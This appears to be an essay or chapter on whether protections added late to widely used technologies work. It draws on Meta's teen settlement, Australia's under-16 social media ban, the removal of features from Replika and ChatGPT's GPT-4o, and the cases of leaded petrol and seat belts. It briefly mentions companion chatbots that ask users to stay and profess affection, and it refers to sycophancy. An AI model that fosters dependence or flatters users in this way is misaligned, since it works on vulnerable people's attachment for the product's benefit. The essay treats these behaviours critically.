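On 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories. The terms, set out in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), need a court's approval. Under-18s will be limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from them, silence notifications during school hours, offer a feed that isn't personalised, and accept an independent auditor. These protections are on by default, a setting Meta had refused for Take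 a Break.

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). This record sum averages $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. The design changes could cost the company more if teenagers switch to other platforms when they reach the two-hour limit.

The settlement has terms meant to address that problem too. The daily limit falls to one hour if TikTok and YouTube accept comparable rules, and Meta then pays about $5 billion more. But News From The States reports that each rival would also have to pay the states about $5.3 billion. Neither company has much reason to agree unless it expects to lose its own cases.

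Nobody yet knows whether the limits will help teenagers. The night block covers the same hours as South Korea's gaming curfew, which seems to have had no effect. The auditor will check whether Meta complies, but that won't show whether teenagers sleep better. The states could have learned much more by introducing the limits at different times in different places and surveying teenagers throughout. They still could if the court or the auditor asks for it, since Meta has months to make the changes.

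### Australia's first year

Australia chose a stronger remedy and planned from the start to measure its effects. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

By the middle of that month, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates, abandoned or held by younger children. This count is therefore a poor guide to how many children have left the platforms.

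The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, and their parents before the law took effect and again three months later. These are some of the results from its *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
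| Parent did not know the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less, because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in or borrow somebody else's account. Most of those who kept accounts hardly had to evade any checks. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said that one had misjudged it. While 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over, few used a VPN, which hides a user's location, or got help from a parent. When Instagram removed one 15-year-old, she scanned her mother's identity document and the app accepted her as a 53-year-old, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026).

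Children's wellbeing barely changed, and 65 per cent said the law had not affected them. Enforcement of the ban was poor, and too few children stopped using social media for the survey to show whether stopping helps. The share using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. If stopping improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, the average across all children would rise by 0.044 × 0.2, or about 0.009 SD. With 803 children and the regulator's strict standard of significance, the survey could reliably detect a change of about 0.08 SD at best.

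The survey also had no comparison group. The children were three months older in the second round and at a different point in the school year, which could have changed their habits even without the law. The regulator plans more rounds over two years, and could compare children just under 16 with those just over.

Later figures are no more encouraging. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study that found 85 per cent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months into the ban. Hannah Jarman, a researcher at Deakin University, surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds during the first eight months, and over nine in ten reported no change in their use, according to The Queenslander. However, the ban does not apply to the 16- and 17-year-olds she surveyed.

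The regulator took a year to issue its first fine, which was A$364,000 against TikTok for allegedly withholding documents. By then, the maximum fine for failing to keep children out had reached A$109.2 million. If a platform would lose young users by checking ages properly while its rivals did not check, it has little reason to hurry until a fine of that size looks likely.

The ban has already left more parents unaware that their children are on social media. A child who is not supposed to have an account may be less willing to tell a parent about a frightening message. Children also spent more time on messaging and video games, and the share using Pinterest, which the law didn't cover, rose from 17 to 22 per cent. The number using AI chatbots did not rise significantly, according to Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*.

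The most hopeful result is that a smaller share of children thought everyone their age was on social media. Fewer also felt that those without it were missing out (36 per cent, down from 43), and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. It is hard for one child to leave when all her friends stay, so a law could help by changing what children expect of each other, even while many disobey it. So far, though, children's beliefs have changed more than their behaviour, and publicity about the ban may simply have persuaded them that their friends had left.

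### When users are already attached

Most Australian children kept their accounts because the platforms were slow to close them. A chatbot's maker, however, can remove a feature for every user at once, which leaves the people who depend on it most with no time to prepare.

Replika is a companion chatbot that many people have used as a romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, the company blocked erotic roleplay for users everywhere, including people who had paid for it. Users complained that their companions had turned cold or no longer seemed to be the same person. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature only for people who had joined before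 February.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, studied the reaction through users' posts and experiments. People who felt the update had changed their companion's identity were more likely to mourn the companion and to value the new version less. In surveys, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other products they owned.

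This is good evidence that the loss hurt some people badly, but it doesn't show how many. Upset people are more likely to post, and someone relieved to be free of a sexual chatbot might not mention it on Reddit. Nobody seems to have followed a representative group of users from before the change to several months after it, so we don't know how long the grief lasted or whether anyone was better off in the end.

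OpenAI went through a similar episode on a larger scale. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users said they had lost a friend, and others said the new model had disrupted their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, and it also made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but protecting users was not its main reason for replacing GPT-4o.

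In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some posters relied on the model for work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the lack of choice did much to turn private complaints into collective protest. As with Replika, the posts show what the most vocal users felt.

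OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. With about 900 million weekly users, that could be as many as 900,000 people. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, and there were about 50 million of them, so the share among people who had the option may have been nearly 2 per cent. Users had also had six months to move to another model, so those who remained were presumably the most attached to GPT-4o or the most reluctant to switch.

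A protective change can hurt these users because it removes what they depend on. By July, the plainer version would take a relationship away from Ruth when she has little other company, and she would feel the loss at once. The change might still be good for her by Christmas, but only if she found other company.

Removing a chatbot's affectionate behaviour hurts more people if the company waits while its user base grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot gains 50,000 users a month and 2 per cent of its users become attached enough to grieve if it changes. If the company removes the affection when the chatbot has 100,000 users, it hurts 2,000 people but prevents 1,000 new attachments a month, so after two months it has prevented as many attachments as it broke. If it waits until the chatbot has a million users, it hurts 20,000 people and takes 20 months to prevent as many attachments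 as it broke.

The company could instead give the plainer version only to new users, as in the panel's rule described earlier. This would prevent the same 1,000 attachments a month, and Replika settled on something similar after its users protested. But the 20,000 people who are already attached would remain at risk, and they may need help most.

### Withdrawing a feature gradually

For those people, a company could make the change in steps. It might tell Ruth in July that the chatbot will become plainer by October, and let her choose a date before then. The chatbot could first stop asking her to stay when she says goodnight, then stop claiming to miss her, and finally stop professing affection. It would keep its memory of her life throughout, so that it did not seem like a stranger. She would have time to ring her sister or go back to the club, and the company could pause the changes if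 she became seriously distressed.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether a gradual change works better than a sudden one. Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for teenagers without publishing any results, and the distress that participants reported at the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial shows only that even a planned ending can hurt. Medicine offers conflicting precedents. Doctors reduce some drugs slowly, such as benzodiazepines for anxiety, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. But *Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation* (Lindson-Hawley and colleagues, 2016), which randomly assigned 697 smokers to cut down first or quit on a single day, found that abrupt quitting worked better. Four weeks after their quit date, 49 per cent of those who quit abruptly were abstinent, compared with 39 per cent of those who cut down first.

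A slow withdrawal could also prolong the misery. Ruth might spend three months dreading October, or use the time to move her evening conversations to a warmer chatbot from a less scrupulous company. To test some of this, a company that had decided on the change anyway could ask attached users to volunteer and randomly assign them to a sudden change with two weeks' notice, a three-month reduction, or a three-month reduction with help finding human company. It should measure distress every week, because a survey six months later would miss a crisis in the first fortnight, and ask whether people had switched to a rival.

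### Leaded petrol and seat belts

Late protections look discouraging in the cases of social media and chatbots, but governments have made other technologies much safer after they had spread at least as widely.

Companies began selling petrol with added lead in the United States in 1923, because the lead stopped engines from knocking. Within two years, public health scientists warned that the exhaust could slowly poison the public. Industry funded much of the research for decades, and the government did little until the 1970s. By then, lead was in the fuel of nearly every car in the country.

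From 1975, most new models had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars had to run on unleaded petrol. Regulators did not try to fix the older cars, and their owners could keep buying leaded petrol until the cars wore out. In 1985, when fewer of the older cars were left, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent within a year. The government banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

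The EPA's analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), put the cost of the rapid cut at about $0.6 billion for 1986 and the benefits at about $7.8 billion. Most of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, the least certain part of the calculation. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total was still about $1.9 billion, or about three times the cost. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle and colleagues, 1994) reported that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. The main reason was the reduction of lead in petrol, though manufacturers had also stopped using lead to seal food cans.

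Late action worked and paid for itself several times over, but it could not undo the harm to people who had grown up breathing leaded exhaust. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022) that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. Much of that exposure came half a century after the first warnings.

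Seat belts are closer to the case of Instagram's safety tools. The United States required them in new cars from 1968, yet in 1983 only about 14 per cent of people wore them. Regulators had tried to make people use them with 1974 models, many of which would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within months. States began to make wearing a belt compulsory in 1984, and by 2016 about 90 per cent of people wore one. The federal road safety agency estimates that belts saved about 330,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. By 2001, all its safety standards, including those for belts, had together added about $839 to the price of an average car.

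A protection that people have to choose to use may therefore have little effect for years, but a large effect once the rules change. The failure of the 1974 system also suggests that a protection may not survive if it annoys enough people, which is a risk for Meta's night block.

Both precedents had advantages that chatbots lack. Researchers could measure lead in blood and count deaths on the road, but they have no similarly direct measure of dependence on a chatbot. Drivers also did not mind what was in their petrol as long as the car ran well, whereas Ruth would mind a great deal if someone removed the affection from her chatbot.

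### Early and late action compared

| | Early action | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | Usually small, since few habits or revenues depend on the product | Often large, as with Meta's settlement, though lead shows that the benefits can be larger |
| Harm already done | Little | Possibly a great deal, and some of it permanent |
| Quality of evidence | Unexposed people are easy to find, but rare and slow harms have not yet appeared | Long records and many cases, but few people left to compare with |
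| Risk of error | Restricting something harmless or useful | Fewer false alarms, but the protection may fail or hurt attached users |

Waiting produces better evidence only if someone collected data early. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so for a while some students had it and similar students elsewhere did not. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared surveys that colleges had already been running for other reasons, and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. The study depended on those surveys, but most of the data had existed for some 15 years. If someone had done the analysis in 2007, Facebook could have added protections when it had tens of millions of users rather than billions.

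Restricting a technology too early is usually less harmful than restricting it too late, because the restriction can be lifted. OpenAI, for example, could have removed a needless restriction on ChatGPT's voice mode within a day. That advantage disappears when an early restriction becomes permanent law, or when it prevents benefits that nobody ever gets to measure.

All this favours acting early when the measure is cheap and reversible, but nobody has compared the same product released with protections from the start and with protections added ten years later. The cases of late action that people study are also unrepresentative. Lead and social media became famous because the harm was serious or widely feared, whereas products that caused a little trouble and then faded left no settlement or ban to study. Early successes are even harder to identify, as with the warnings about biased machine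 learning.

Comparing countries that acted at different times helps only a little. Governments that restrict a technology early probably differ in other ways from those that wait, such as how well they enforce their laws, and those that wait can learn from neighbours who went first. Australia's experience may help the next country improve its age checks, and that country's ban would then work better for reasons unrelated to the delay.

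A company could directly measure part of the harm caused by delay by giving every consenting new user the affectionate chatbot, then switching each one to the plainer version after a month, six months or a year, chosen at random. If the people who switched after a year suffered much more than those who switched after a month, the difference would be the harm that waiting does to a user like Ruth. It would not include the effects on her firm, which by then might have stopped training people to do without the chatbot.
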